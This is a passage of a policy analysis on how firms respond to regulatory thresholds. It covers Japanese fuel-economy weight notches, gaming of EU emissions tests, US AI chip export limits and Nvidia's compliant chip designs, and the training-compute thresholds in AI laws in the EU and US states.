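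In 2009 the government introduced a new schedule with different, more closely spaced thresholds, and the clusters moved to the new thresholds. That shift is very hard to explain except as a response to the rules. A popular chassis that happened to weigh 1,520 kilograms could have caused a cluster at that weight, but it would not explain the move. Kei cars, the very small class whose engine limit encouraged turbochargers, also clustered at their weight thresholds.

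Ito and Sallee estimate that the policy led carmakers to make about 10 percent of Japanese vehicles heavier, by an average of 110 kilograms. Heavier cars burn more fuel, so the added weight partly defeated the purpose of the standard.

### What a bunching estimate can miss

Ito and Sallee assumed that no car moved up by more than one step. Some probably did, so the true weight increases were probably larger. The assumption matters more after 2009 because the steps were narrower. The estimated increases for ordinary cars fell to between 50 and 92 kilograms, but this partly reflects the method. Under this assumption, a car can't gain more than 120 kilograms on a 120-kilogram step.

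The method also measures only part of a standard's effect on weight. Making any car lighter improves its fuel economy, so a flat standard would also encourage carmakers to cut weight. The smooth curve represents the weights they would have chosen under an equally demanding flat standard, not the weights they would have chosen with no standard.

A bunching estimate needs many products near the threshold. Ito and Sallee had so few kei cars at 1,020 kilograms that they could not tell whether the small excess there was real. The same problem would affect a search for AI models just below a legal compute threshold.

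It also needs a threshold. The American standards now set targets that ease gradually as vehicles get larger. A carmaker gains a little from each added inch and has no particular size to aim for, so the whole fleet could grow without producing a cluster.

The cost estimate is rougher than the weight estimate. Ito and Sallee put the cost at about $1 billion a year, all of it from the danger that heavier cars pose to other people. An extra 1,000 pounds raises the chance that a vehicle is involved in a death during its lifetime by 0.09 percentage points, so an extra 110 kilograms (242 pounds) raises it by about 0.022 points. They value a life at $9.3 million, which makes the cost about $2,026 per car. Japan sells around 5 million new cars a year, and if 10 percent are heavier by that much, the total is about $1 billion and about 109 additional deaths over the lifetimes of each year's cars.

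The last step is shaky because the 10 percent refers to versions on offer and isn't weighted by sales. If the heavier versions sold poorly, the cost would be lower. But the cost figure also leaves out the extra fuel and added material.

### Why governments adjust targets for size

The United States had a flat standard until regulators decided that it encouraged carmakers to build small cars, which the regulators considered unsafe. *Automobile and Light Truck Fuel Economy* (Yacobucci and Bamberger, 2007) describes a 2006 rule that made light-truck standards depend on a vehicle's footprint, the area of the rectangle between its wheels, from model year 2008. Standards for cars followed a few years later.

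Ito and Sallee think the safety argument for size-based standards rests on a misunderstanding. A larger car protects its own occupants, who can take that into account when they buy it, but is more dangerous to everyone else. Ito and Sallee think the cost of compliance is a better argument. In 2012 a Honda Accord with a 3.5-litre engine was much further from a flat standard than a Volkswagen Jetta with a 2.5-litre engine. Each further improvement tends to cost more than the last, so it is expensive to require a large improvement from the Accord and a small one from the Jetta. A size-based standard requires about the same improvement from both.

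Tradable credits can achieve the same thing without rewarding size. Under a flat standard, the maker of the Accord could buy credits from a company that can improve its cars more cheaply. Ito and Sallee simulated the options for Japan, using carmakers' responses to a subsidy that the government introduced in 2009 for individual models that exceeded their targets. A carmaker whose model just missed the subsidy could improve its fuel economy, add weight to reach an easier target, or do both, and its choice showed which was cheaper. In the simulation, weight-based standards did better than a flat standard without trading, though the added weight offset part of the gain. They were an imperfect substitute for trading because weight is only a rough guide to how much it costs to improve a car.

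So a government that lets carmakers trade credits has little efficiency reason to adjust its standard for vehicle size, though it may have a political one. Some people argue that the American rule was meant to help Detroit's carmakers, which have an advantage in large vehicles.

### Test results and road use in Europe

Every vehicle standard also depends on a test, and carmakers can prepare for the test as well as redesign the car. The European Union announced its first binding limits on cars' carbon dioxide emissions in 2007 and phased them in between 2012 and 2015. No carmaker met the limits in 2007, and carmakers that changed nothing would have owed an average of €1,250 per vehicle. Several countries also began to tax cars by their official emissions. Germany added a charge based on carbon dioxide to its annual car tax in 2009.

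The official figures came from a laboratory test in which a driver ran the car on rollers through a fixed series of speeds. The EU had used the same test for about a decade before the limits, so test changes do not affect comparisons of cars from before and after 2007.

Reynaert and Sallee (2019), in *Who Benefits When Firms Game Corrective Policies?*, made that comparison with records from a Dutch fuel-card company. When drivers filled up, they entered the reading on their odometer, so the records showed how much fuel each car used between visits. After removing unreliable entries, Reynaert and Sallee had 24 million transactions from 266,000 drivers. For each one they calculated

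gap = (road fuel use − official fuel use) ÷ official fuel use

On-road fuel use exceeded the official figure by around 12 percent for the oldest models and almost 55 percent for those released in 2014. Official fuel use fell from 6.2 litres per 100 kilometres for 2006 models to less than 4 for 2014 models, but the 2014 models used 5.9 on the road. Reynaert and Sallee calculate that about 65 percent of the official improvement since the policy began was false.

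The test rules did not expressly forbid modified test cars, and carmakers paid the laboratories that ran the tests. According to media and industry accounts, carmakers taped over the seams of test cars, removed the side mirrors and roof racks, and over-inflated the tyres. They could also tune engines to do especially well at the speeds in the test. The fuel-card data show the combined effect of such methods, but not how much each contributed.

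Most of the drivers had company cars and did not pay for their own fuel, so they may have driven less carefully than other people. This could inflate the gap in every year, but it would explain the increase only if their driving had changed compared with everyone else's. Drivers may also have become more careless as cars became more efficient. If so, the gap should have grown faster for diesels, which were about 30 percent more efficient than petrol cars, and it did not. Adjusting for the model, the distance driven and the month of each visit barely changed the result. Allowing for the age of the car reduced the estimated rise from 41 to 34 percentage points.

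The study has no unregulated carmakers for comparison, and the EU policy had no notches that would cause bunching. The evidence that the limits caused the gap is therefore its timing, its growth at every major carmaker, and the lack of a convincing alternative explanation. This evidence is weaker than the moving clusters in Japan, but the gap grew so much and so suddenly that the limits and the new taxes very probably explain most of the increase.

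When carmakers game the standard, some buyers choose the wrong car because they believe the label. But meeting the standard honestly would have raised costs and pushed buyers towards cars they liked less. In simulations, Reynaert and Sallee find that buyers gain about ten times as much from avoiding this as they lose from bad information, so they benefit overall, even when they believe the label. The loss is to the climate, and Reynaert and Sallee value the missing emissions cuts across Europe at $1.2 billion a year between 2010 and 2014, assuming $40 per ton of carbon.

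### The Volkswagen defeat device

Volkswagen's diesel scandal of 2015 concerned a different pollutant, nitrogen oxides, and was plainly cheating. The company had installed software, known as a defeat device, that detected the laboratory test and ran the full emissions controls only during it. On the road, the cars emitted far more than the legal limit.

Taping up a test car and using a defeat device can look alike in the data, because both produce a figure that doesn't describe the car a customer drives. They differ in law and in what regulators knew. The test rules didn't expressly ban modified cars, whereas American law specifically banned defeat devices, and Volkswagen hid its software from the officials who certified its cars. Volkswagen's fraud also can't account for the gap in fuel use, which was largest at Renault, Toyota and Ford.

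### Plug-in hybrids and the utility factor

The EU began introducing a more realistic test in 2017 and also required new cars to record their own fuel use. In 2024 the European Commission published results for cars registered in 2021. Petrol and diesel cars emitted roughly 20 percent more carbon dioxide on the road than in the test. Plug-in hybrids emitted about three and a half times their official figure.

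A plug-in hybrid has an engine and a battery that the owner can charge from the mains. Its emissions depend on how often the owner does so, which no laboratory can measure. The test therefore measures the car once with a charged battery and once with an empty one, and combines the results:

official emissions = *U* × charged emissions + (1 − *U*) × empty emissions

*U* is the utility factor, the rule's assumed share of driving done on a charged battery. It rises with the car's electric range. Under the original formula, a car with a range of 60 kilometres had a utility factor of about 0.8. Suppose the car emits nothing when charged and 160 grams per kilometre when the battery is empty. Its official figure is 0.2 × 160, or 32 grams. If its owners do only 30 percent of their driving on a charged battery, the true average is 0.7 × 160, or 112 grams, three and a half times the official figure.

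Carmakers could benefit from this without falsifying anything. A plug-in hybrid can achieve its official figure if the driver charges it often enough, but an employee whose company pays for petrol and not for electricity at home has little reason to charge it. Each sale still lowered the manufacturer's official average emissions, which allowed it to sell other cars with higher emissions.

In 2023 the EU amended the formula to lower the utility factor in two steps. At a range of 60 kilometres, the factor falls from about 0.8 to 0.5 for new models from 2025, with a further cut to about 0.3 scheduled from 2027. The official figure for the car in the example rises from 32 grams to about 80, and then to 112, without any change to the car.

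The corrected formula still uses an average, so it gives two cars with the same range the same utility factor, even if one company's customers charge every night and the other's never do. A manufacturer can therefore improve its official figure by fitting a bigger battery, but not by persuading its customers to plug in. Basing the figure on the cars' own fuel records would also reward manufacturers for getting customers to charge.

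## Export limits on AI chip performance, 2022 to 2026

In October 2022 the United States began to require licences for exports of the most powerful AI chips to China. Within weeks, Chinese firms were offering servers with a new Nvidia chip that fell just outside the requirement. The rule was the first limit on AI computing that led to chips designed to fit under it. There are too few AI chip models to estimate bunching below the limit, so the evidence comes from the chips' specifications and Nvidia's statements about them.

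The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security issued *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) to limit China's access to advanced computing, which the bureau said China was using for weapons design, military planning and surveillance. The rule was formally a trigger threshold, since exporters could apply for a licence. But the bureau reviewed most applications with a presumption of denial, so in practice the rule was close to a ceiling.

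### The two conditions of 2022

The rule covered a chip only if it met both of these conditions:

- Its processing speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation, came to 4,800 or more.
- It could exchange 600 gigabytes per second (GB/s) or more with other chips, adding both directions together. Traffic with the chip's own memory did not count.

A chip that performs 300 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers scores 300 × 16 = 4,800, and a chip that performs 600 trillion on 8-bit numbers gets the same score.

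The bureau included the second condition because large models don't fit on one chip. Developers train them on hundreds or thousands of chips that have to exchange results at every step, so a chip with slow links is less useful for this work. Nvidia's A100, then the standard chip for training large models, performed 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which gave it a score of 4,992, and exchanged data at exactly 600 GB/s. The bureau had evidently set the limits so that they would just cover the A100.

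The rule was weak because it covered only chips that met both conditions. Nvidia could keep a chip exempt by reducing whichever feature its customers would miss less.

### The A800 and H800

Nvidia reduced bandwidth to 400 GB/s in its A800. HotHardware's *NVIDIA's A800 Data Center GPU Sidesteps US Ban On Chip Exports* reported that the other main specifications were virtually the same as the A100's. An Nvidia spokesperson, quoted by Euronews (2022), said the chip met the government's "clear test" and "cannot be programmed to exceed it". The second phrase matters because the rule also covered any chip that a user could reprogram to reach 600 GB/s.

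Nvidia's spokesperson said the A800 had gone into production in the third quarter, before the October rule came out. Nvidia knew the general form of the test before the rule's release. At the end of August, it had disclosed that the government was restricting the A100, its successor the H100, and any future chip that matched the A100 in both processing performance and the speed of its links to other chips.

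The H800 was an H100 modified in the same way. Data Center Dynamics' *Nvidia creates pared back H100 GPU for export to China called H800* reported that bandwidth was cut by about half and named Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent as users. TechPowerUp reported a cut from 600 to 300 GB/s for the plug-in card version. The version used in eight-chip servers was cut from 900 to 400 GB/s. The H800's processing score was about 15,800, more than three times the 4,800 in the rule, but the chip could still be legally exported without a licence.

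The effect on training depends on how much the chips can communicate while they calculate. Suppose each training step needs 100 milliseconds of arithmetic and then 25 of communication. Halving the bandwidth doubles the communication to 50 milliseconds, so the step takes 150 milliseconds instead of 125, or 20 percent longer. If the chips can send one batch of results while they calculate the next, the step takes 100 milliseconds at either bandwidth, and the cut doesn't slow training. Real training is somewhere in between. It takes skilled work to get near full overlap, and some exchanges can't overlap because the next calculation needs their results.

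### DeepSeek's work on the H800

The best public account of that work comes from DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company. Its technical report of December 2024 describes training its V3 model on 2,048 H800s. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion for each token. It sends each token to a few specialised parts, called experts, which sit on different chips, so the chips have to exchange a lot of data. According to the report, this communication would have taken about as long as the arithmetic.

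DeepSeek's engineers wrote a schedule that overlapped computation and communication almost completely. They limited each token to experts on at most four servers. Because the links were slow, they also set aside 20 of each chip's 132 processing units to manage communication, which left fewer for arithmetic. Separately, they did most of the calculations with 8-bit numbers, which is faster but less precise.

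V3's training run took 2.79 million chip-hours. At an assumed $2 an hour, that is $5.6 million, excluding earlier research and failed experiments. The rule of thumb for training compute gives about 6 × 37 billion active parameters × 14.8 trillion tokens, or 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

People disagree about whether the export limits caused this efficiency. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in a 2024 interview that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, argued in January 2025 that many of V3's design choices make sense only for a company stuck with H800s. DeepSeek's engineers partly supported this in a 2025 paper on V3's hardware, where they wrote that they had avoided one common way of dividing a model among chips because the H800's reduced links made it inefficient.

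Dario Amodei, head of the American AI company Anthropic, disagreed in an essay published the same month as Thompson's. He argued that the cost of reaching a given level of performance was already falling about fourfold a year, and that V3 roughly fit that trend. Amodei competes with DeepSeek and favours export controls, but his argument doesn't depend on his motives. Using fewer parameters per token and shorter numbers saves money on any chip.

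A technical detail also casts doubt on the stronger claim. The export version had slower links between the eight chips inside a server, but much of DeepSeek's scheduling dealt with traffic between servers, which goes over a separate network that buyers of the unrestricted H100 also used. It is therefore likely that the rule caused a few specific choices, such as the one the engineers named, and that most of the savings would have been worth pursuing anyway. Nobody can test this by rerunning the work with the same staff and unrestricted chips. Chinese firms have also saved compute by distillation, training their models on the outputs of American ones, which doesn't depend on link speeds.

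### The 2023 revision

By the time DeepSeek published, the H800 had been off the market for a year. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) reported that some uncontrolled chips had turned out to be nearly as good for training as controlled ones. The new rule dropped the bandwidth condition, as the National Law Review noted, so slower links no longer helped. It replaced the old score with *total processing performance*, or TPP:

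TPP = 2 × trillions of multiply-and-add steps per second × bits per operation

The formula has a factor of 2 because each step consists of a multiplication and an addition. A chip that performs 150 trillion steps a second on 16-bit numbers has a TPP of 2 × 150 × 16 = 4,800, which is the same threshold as before.

A limit on processing alone would have invited makers to sell more, smaller chips. The bureau therefore added a second measure:

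performance density = TPP ÷ chip area in square millimetres

The A800 has a TPP of 4,992 and an area of 826 square millimetres, so its density is about 6.0. If Nvidia had split it into three equal chips, each would have had a TPP of 1,664 and the same density, and the rule would still have covered them. Four equal chips would have been exempt, because the rule doesn't cover chips with a TPP below 1,600, but the buyer would then have had to connect four times as many chips.

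For chips made for data centres, the limits on exports to China were as follows.

| TPP | Performance density | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| 4,800 or more | Any | Licence, usually refused |
| 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more | Licence, usually refused |
| 2,400 to 4,800 | 1.6 to 5.92 | Notice to the bureau, which had 25 days to object |
| 1,600 or more | 3.2 to 5.92 | Notice to the bureau, which had 25 days to object |

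Chips for other uses, such as gaming, were exempt below a TPP of 4,800. Nvidia's RTX 4090 gaming card had a TPP of about 5,285. At the end of 2023 the company released a version for China, the RTX 4090 D, with 11 percent fewer processing cores and a TPP of about 4,707.

### The H20

Nvidia's new data-centre chip for China was the H20, which Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China* describes as specially designed to meet the export limits. The H20 was below both thresholds for even the notice requirement. It performs 296 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so its TPP is 2,368, just under 2,400. Its area is 814 square millimetres, so its density is 2.9, under 3.2.

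Nvidia used the same silicon design as in the H100 but disabled most of its processing capacity. This also lowered the chip's performance density, because the rule divides TPP by the whole area of the chip, including the disabled parts. A chip with the same TPP and an area of less than 740 square millimetres would have required notice. The rule therefore rewarded wasted silicon, much as Japan's fuel rules rewarded carmakers that added weight to reach an easier target.

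Nvidia did not reduce anything the new rule left out. These figures come from the company's specifications for the server versions, except TPP and density, which are calculated from those specifications.

| Chip | TPP | Performance density | Links to other chips (GB/s) | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 600 | 2,000 |
| A800 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 400 | 2,000 |
| H100 | 15,800 | 19.4 | 900 | 3,350 |
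| H800 | 15,800 | 19.4 | 400 | 3,350 |
| H20 | 2,368 | 2.9 | 900 | 4,000 |
| H200 | 15,800 | 19.4 | 900 | 4,800 |

Memory bandwidth is the speed at which a chip can read its memory, and it often limits how fast a model can answer. To produce each token, the chip has to read every parameter in use but performs only about two operations with each. A model with 70 billion parameters stored as 8-bit numbers fills 70 gigabytes. The H20 needs 17.5 milliseconds to read them and less than half a millisecond for the arithmetic, so it can produce about 57 tokens a second for one user. The H100 has nearly seven times the processing power but takes 20.9 milliseconds to read the same parameters, so it produces about 48.

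The H20's advantage shrinks when a company serves many users at once, because the chip can read the parameters once and use them for everybody. In this example, arithmetic becomes the bottleneck at about 37 users on the H20 and about 300 on the H100. Reading a long question is also mostly arithmetic, because the chip processes all its tokens together. But each user's conversation also takes up memory, which the chip has to read again for every token it generates, so long answers favour the H20. The H20 was poor for training but good for much of inference, and inference became more valuable as developers began to get better answers by having models reason for longer.

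### Licences and Chinese import limits

In April 2025 the Trump administration stopped sales of the H20. Nvidia told investors that the licence requirement also applied to any chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth or interconnect bandwidth. This was the first time officials had restricted the feature that made the chip useful. They allowed sales again three months later, according to Becher.

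The next chip officials allowed, the H200, was much better. It is an H100 with faster and larger memory, and President Trump said after a summit with Xi Jinping that he would let approved Chinese customers buy it. Under the policy that followed in January 2026, officials would individually review exports of chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s. The H200 is well below both limits, and AMD's competing MI325X, with a TPP of about 20,900, is just below the TPP limit. Officials seem to have set the limits around existing products, as in 2022, but this time to allow them. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) adds that the chips, which a Taiwanese company makes, had to pass through the United States, where they were subject to a 25 percent tariff.

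The US government approved ten Chinese buyers for Nvidia's H200 chips, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. The Chinese government then held the chips back because it wanted Chinese companies to depend less on American technology. Quaggin (2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*) reported in July that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the US export bureau, had told Congress that very few had arrived. The first deliveries under Chinese import licences came in August. James (2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*) put each company's US allowance at up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside mainland China, and judged that Chinese-made chips had already taken the market.

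By November several large Chinese internet companies had about 10,000 H200s each, and about 600,000 more were in storage in Hong Kong, according to AsiaOne. On 17 November Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company had sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the previous quarter and was no longer shipping any, but she gave no reason. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reported that Kessler had been pressing staff to approve sales faster, so China's limit on this chip was tighter than the U.S. limit in 2026.

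### Did the limits work?

One view is that regulators closed each gap and kept a real difference in performance. According to Export Compliance Daily, the bureau said in 2023 that it needed the revision to control chips that fell below the 2022 thresholds but were still useful for training advanced AI with military applications. The revision ended sales of the A800 and H800 about a year after the A800 appeared. The H20 had only 15 percent of the H100's processing power, so a Chinese developer needed nearly seven H20s to match the arithmetic speed of one H100. Smugglers also brought chips into China, but they broke the rule rather than designing around it.

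The other view is that Nvidia treated each limit as a product specification. It responded to the 2022 rule with the A800 and H800 and to the 2023 rule with the H20 and RTX 4090 D, each time keeping the features that the rule did not cover. Chinese firms also had more than half a year to buy H800s, which kept working after the rule changed. DeepSeek trained V3 on H800s in 2024.

Each view is right about different years. The 2022 rule did little to restrain training, because good engineering could make up for most of the lost bandwidth. The 2023 rule restrained training much more, because nothing else on the chip can make up for lost processing power, but it barely limited inference for small numbers of users. The gap narrowed again in 2026 because the US government licensed a better chip, the H200, a decision that no choice of measure could have prevented. The H200 has about 44 percent of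 the processing power of the B200, from Nvidia's next generation.

### Remote access

A Chinese company can also rent chips that never enter China. A commenter on the 2022 rule warned about this, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) replied in 2023 that it shared the concern and was considering what to do. It issued a rule three years later. *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says the aim is to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around the export limits.

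The rule took effect on 19 November 2026. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's guide, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters need a licence if they know their chips will go into a data centre that provides Chinese companies with more than 12 million TPP in total, or about 760 H200s. Data centres already above the limit have 90 days to get a licence.

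The limit covers two kinds of evasion that defeated earlier caps. It applies to later changes of use, so an operator can't install the chips for other customers and then switch them to Chinese ones. It also applies to the combined total of linked data centres that share work. In 2023 the bureau had interpreted its separate limit on supercomputers more narrowly. That limit counts processing power within 41,600 cubic feet, and the bureau said it didn't cover computers connected over long distances through the internet. Morrison Foerster advises operators with several sites to consider whether the bureau would count the sites together, and whether to separate the computing they provide to Chinese customers.

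The 12 million limit applies to how much computing power a customer can use at one time, but not how long the customer can use it. DeepSeek's training run took about 57 days on 2,048 H800s, which had a total TPP of about 32 million. The same run would take about five months on 760 H200s, which each do arithmetic as fast as an H800, and the data centre would not need a licence.

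## Training-compute thresholds in law, 2023 to 2026

Chip export rules restrict how fast hardware can calculate. Governments also began to regulate AI models by their training compute in October 2023, when the United States set the first threshold by executive order. The European Union, California and New York have since put others into law. Developers may train models above these thresholds, but they then have to report to the government, test the model or publish their safety plans.

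### The 2024 debate over compute

Lawmakers wanted to identify the most capable models early. Nobody can test a model's abilities before it exists, but a developer has to reserve chips in advance and can use that reservation to estimate the training compute. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) argued that compute was the best measure available. It is easy to calculate, and an outside party such as a cloud company can check it. It is also proportional to the cost of training, so a high threshold exempts small firms. Above all, it tracked capability. Research on *scaling laws* had found that a model's prediction errors fall in a regular way as its training compute rises.

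Heim and Koessler also thought a compute threshold would be hard to circumvent, because a developer that uses less compute will generally get a weaker and therefore less dangerous model. They acknowledged that better algorithms reduce the compute needed to reach a given level of performance, but called this gradual progress rather than active circumvention. That distinction about motive is fair, but it doesn't help a regulator much, because a capable model ends up below the threshold either way.

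Sara Hooker, who then led the research lab of the AI company Cohere, argued in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that the link between compute and risk was too loose and changeable to build rules on. Llama 3 8B, a small model that Meta released in 2024, outperformed Falcon 180B from the year before, even though training Falcon took about five times as many operations (about 4 × 10^24 compared with 7 × 10^23, by the usual rule of thumb). Heim and Koessler replied that Hooker had neglected the purpose of thresholds. In their view, thresholds should be used only to select models for a closer look, and tests of the models themselves should determine what precautions they need.

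Two years later, the idea of compute thresholds as a first filter has held up better than the claim about circumvention. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) finds broad agreement among researchers that the thresholds are useful for screening but can't be a whole system of regulation. Two models are also clear examples of the looseness that worried Hooker. DeepSeek's V3 was trained with about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a third of the EU's threshold, and performed close to the best American models of late 2024. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that ESM3, a biology model trained with 10^24 operations, could belong in the EU's most strictly regulated category.

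### What the laws require

| Instrument | Threshold (operations) | Main duties above it | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10^26 | Notify the government, report on security, share results of adversarial testing | Revoked in January 2025 |
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | Notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, reduce serious risks, report incidents, maintain cybersecurity | In force |
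| California SB 53 | 10^26 | Publish a report on each new model, report safety incidents; large companies also publish a safety framework | In force |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | 10^26 | Much the same as California | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

The executive order's threshold had little practical effect. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) reports that no known model had passed 10^26 operations by the end of 2024, a few weeks before the order was revoked. About 20 models had passed the EU's threshold of 10^25.

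Under the EU law, a model trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations is presumed to have "high-impact capabilities", meaning that it matches or exceeds the most advanced models, and so to pose systemic risk. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how a developer can contest this. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass the threshold, which may be before training starts. It can then submit evidence, such as actual or forecast benchmark scores, that the model is not among the most advanced. The developer bears the burden of proof, and the duties for models with systemic risk apply while the Commission decides. The Commission will not accept the argument that a model is safe because the developer has added safeguards.

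The duties have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not fine anyone for the first year. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission can now evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine a developer up to 3 percent of global turnover or €15 million.

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and a heavily amended version in March 2026. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) says the amended version closely tracks the California law in many respects. The amended text, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), requires any developer above 10^26 training operations to publish basic facts about each new model and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework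 for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. About every three months, they must send the state a summary of any assessment of the risks from using their models internally.

The revenue threshold is a second notch, but it is difficult to design around. The law counts the revenue of affiliated companies, so a developer can't get below the threshold by moving its training into a subsidiary.

### How strong the incentive is

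A developer that stays below a trigger threshold saves only the cost of the duties, which is fairly small for the largest companies. The New York legislature noted in the act that the major developers had already published safety frameworks voluntarily. Nvidia had much more at stake under the chip export rules, since it stood to lose most of its Chinese sales if it didn't redesign its products.

The incentive to avoid a threshold also depends on how far above it a developer plans to go. A company planning a run of 1.2 × 10^25 operations could avoid the EU presumption by cutting its compute by a sixth, which would make the model only slightly worse. A company planning 10^26 would have to cut its compute by nine-tenths. Heim and Koessler's argument that circumvention reduces a model's capability is therefore convincing for the second company but weak for the first.

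The EU also has a safeguard that most older caps lacked. The Commission can designate a model below 10^25 as posing systemic risk if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of models above, so staying just under the threshold doesn't guarantee an exemption. But this power deters less if nobody knows how the Commission will use it. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation*, citing an internal document, that the Commission had given low priority in 2026 to rules on the criteria for designation.

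### What counts as training compute

The executive order applied to any model "trained using" more than 10^26 operations. Pistillo and Villalobos point out that the order did not make clear whether fine-tuning (further training on specially chosen data) counted towards the total. A developer could therefore have pretrained a model to just under the threshold and used the rest of the compute for fine-tuning.

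Heim and Koessler had recommended counting only pretraining. Fine-tuning usually took about 1 percent as much compute as pretraining, and 14 percent in the largest ordinary case they knew of, so they thought measuring again after each round was not worth the trouble. Legislators did not take this advice. A count of pretraining alone would now miss more of the total, because developers have since put much more compute into reinforcement learning. New York's total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* says the final act follows California's definition of which models are covered.

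The European Commission's guidelines go further. As a general principle, they say developers should count all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities. They also treat everything a developer does to a model after its main pretraining run starts as part of the same model, so splitting the training into stages doesn't restart the count. The guidelines then address several ways a developer might otherwise lower its total.

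- *Synthetic data*, text or other material that a model generates for training, counts if it is not public. If a developer generates 100 samples and keeps the best ten, it must count the compute for all 100.
- If a developer builds a model by merging existing models or starts from existing weights (trained parameters), it must count the compute that went into them.
- If a developer uses distillation, the compute that trained the stronger model does not count.
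- Compute for safety tests, failed experiments and separate reward models, which score a model's answers during reinforcement learning, does not count either.

The exemption for distillation is the widest gap in this list. As first signed, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) also covered a model distilled from one above the threshold, if the compute for its final training run cost more than $5 million, slightly less than the $5.6 million estimate for DeepSeek's V3 run. The amended act does not mention distillation.

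The same original text applied to a model above 10^26 operations only if its compute also cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices. An Nvidia H100 running at 40 percent of its top 16-bit speed performs about 1.4 × 10^18 operations an hour, so 10^26 operations take about 70 million chip-hours. At $2 an hour that run costs $140 million and the law would have applied, but at $1.40 the same run costs just under $100 million and would have been exempt. Requiring both conditions would therefore have weakened the law as computing became cheaper. The amendment also removed the cost condition.

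### When another company modifies the model

Under the EU guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model generally takes on a developer's duties only if it uses more than a third as much compute as the original training. If one company trains a model with 9 × 10^24 operations, just under the EU threshold, and a second, independent company trains it further with 4 × 10^24, the second company exceeds the one-third limit and has to count the first company's compute as well. The total is 1.3 × 10^25, so the presumption applies.

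If the second company adds only 2 × 10^24, the total of 1.1 × 10^25 is still over the threshold. But the addition is 22 percent of the original, so the second company would normally have no duties as a developer, and the first company's model is still below the threshold. The gap is narrow, and the one-third test is only indicative. The guidelines exclude work done on the original developer's behalf, so a company can't exploit the gap by hiring a contractor.

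New York's text seems to have a wider gap. It defines a frontier developer as a person who has used, or intends to use, enough compute to pass the threshold. If two unrelated companies each put 6 × 10^25 operations into the same model, the total of 1.2 × 10^26 passes the threshold, but on a literal reading neither company is a frontier developer. SB 1047, a vetoed California bill, had a separate threshold for some modifications. Pistillo and Villalobos report that it would have covered anyone who spent more than $10 million fine-tuning a model already above 10^26 operations, using at least 3 × 10^25 operations to do so.

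### One model under two laws

Suppose a developer pretrains a model with 250 billion parameters on 40 trillion tokens, which takes 6 × 250 billion × 40 trillion, or 6 × 10^25, operations. It uses another 2.5 × 10^25 operations for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and 2.5 × 10^25 more to generate private training data with another company's freely available model.

| Use of compute | Operations | EU guidelines | New York, as amended |
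|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 6 × 10^25 | Counts | Counts |
| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | 2.5 × 10^25 | Counts | Counts |
| Generating private synthetic data | 2.5 × 10^25 | Counts | Not mentioned |
| Training the other company's model | 1.5 × 10^26 | Does not count | Not mentioned |
| Training a reward model | 10^24 | Does not count | Not mentioned |
| **Total of items that clearly count** | | **1.1 × 10^26** | **8.5 × 10^25** |

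The model is far above the EU threshold. In New York, it is below 10^26 if only the listed items count, and above it if the state counts generating the data as part of training. The act says the total "shall include" the listed items, which does not rule out others.

Now suppose every stage uses a tenth as much compute. The EU total is 1.1 × 10^25, still over the threshold, but the guidelines exclude the compute used to generate publicly accessible synthetic data, because a developer may be unable to tell such data apart from other public data. If the developer published its synthetic data, its total would apparently fall to 8.5 × 10^24, below the threshold, without any change to the model. Competitors could then use the data, however, and the Commission might object that the exemption was not meant for data a developer had made itself. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court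 of Justice can settle what the law means.

### Estimates and verification

The EU guidelines accept two ways of estimating the total. One is the familiar rule of 6 × parameters × tokens. The other uses the hardware:

training compute = number of chips × seconds of use × top speed per chip × share of that speed achieved

DeepSeek's V3 run took 2.79 million chip-hours. The H800's top 16-bit speed is about 989 trillion operations a second, so the chips could have performed at most 9.9 × 10^24 operations. If they achieved a third of that, the total was 3.3 × 10^24, the same as the first method gives, and if they achieved 40 percent, it was 4.0 × 10^24. The guidelines allow an error of 30 percent either way, so a developer could report 7.7 × 10^24 in good faith when the true total was 10^25.

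The EU guidelines count every operation equally, whatever its precision, so a developer that switches to 8-bit training does not lower its compute count. US export rules, by contrast, give an 8-bit operation half the weight of a 16-bit one.

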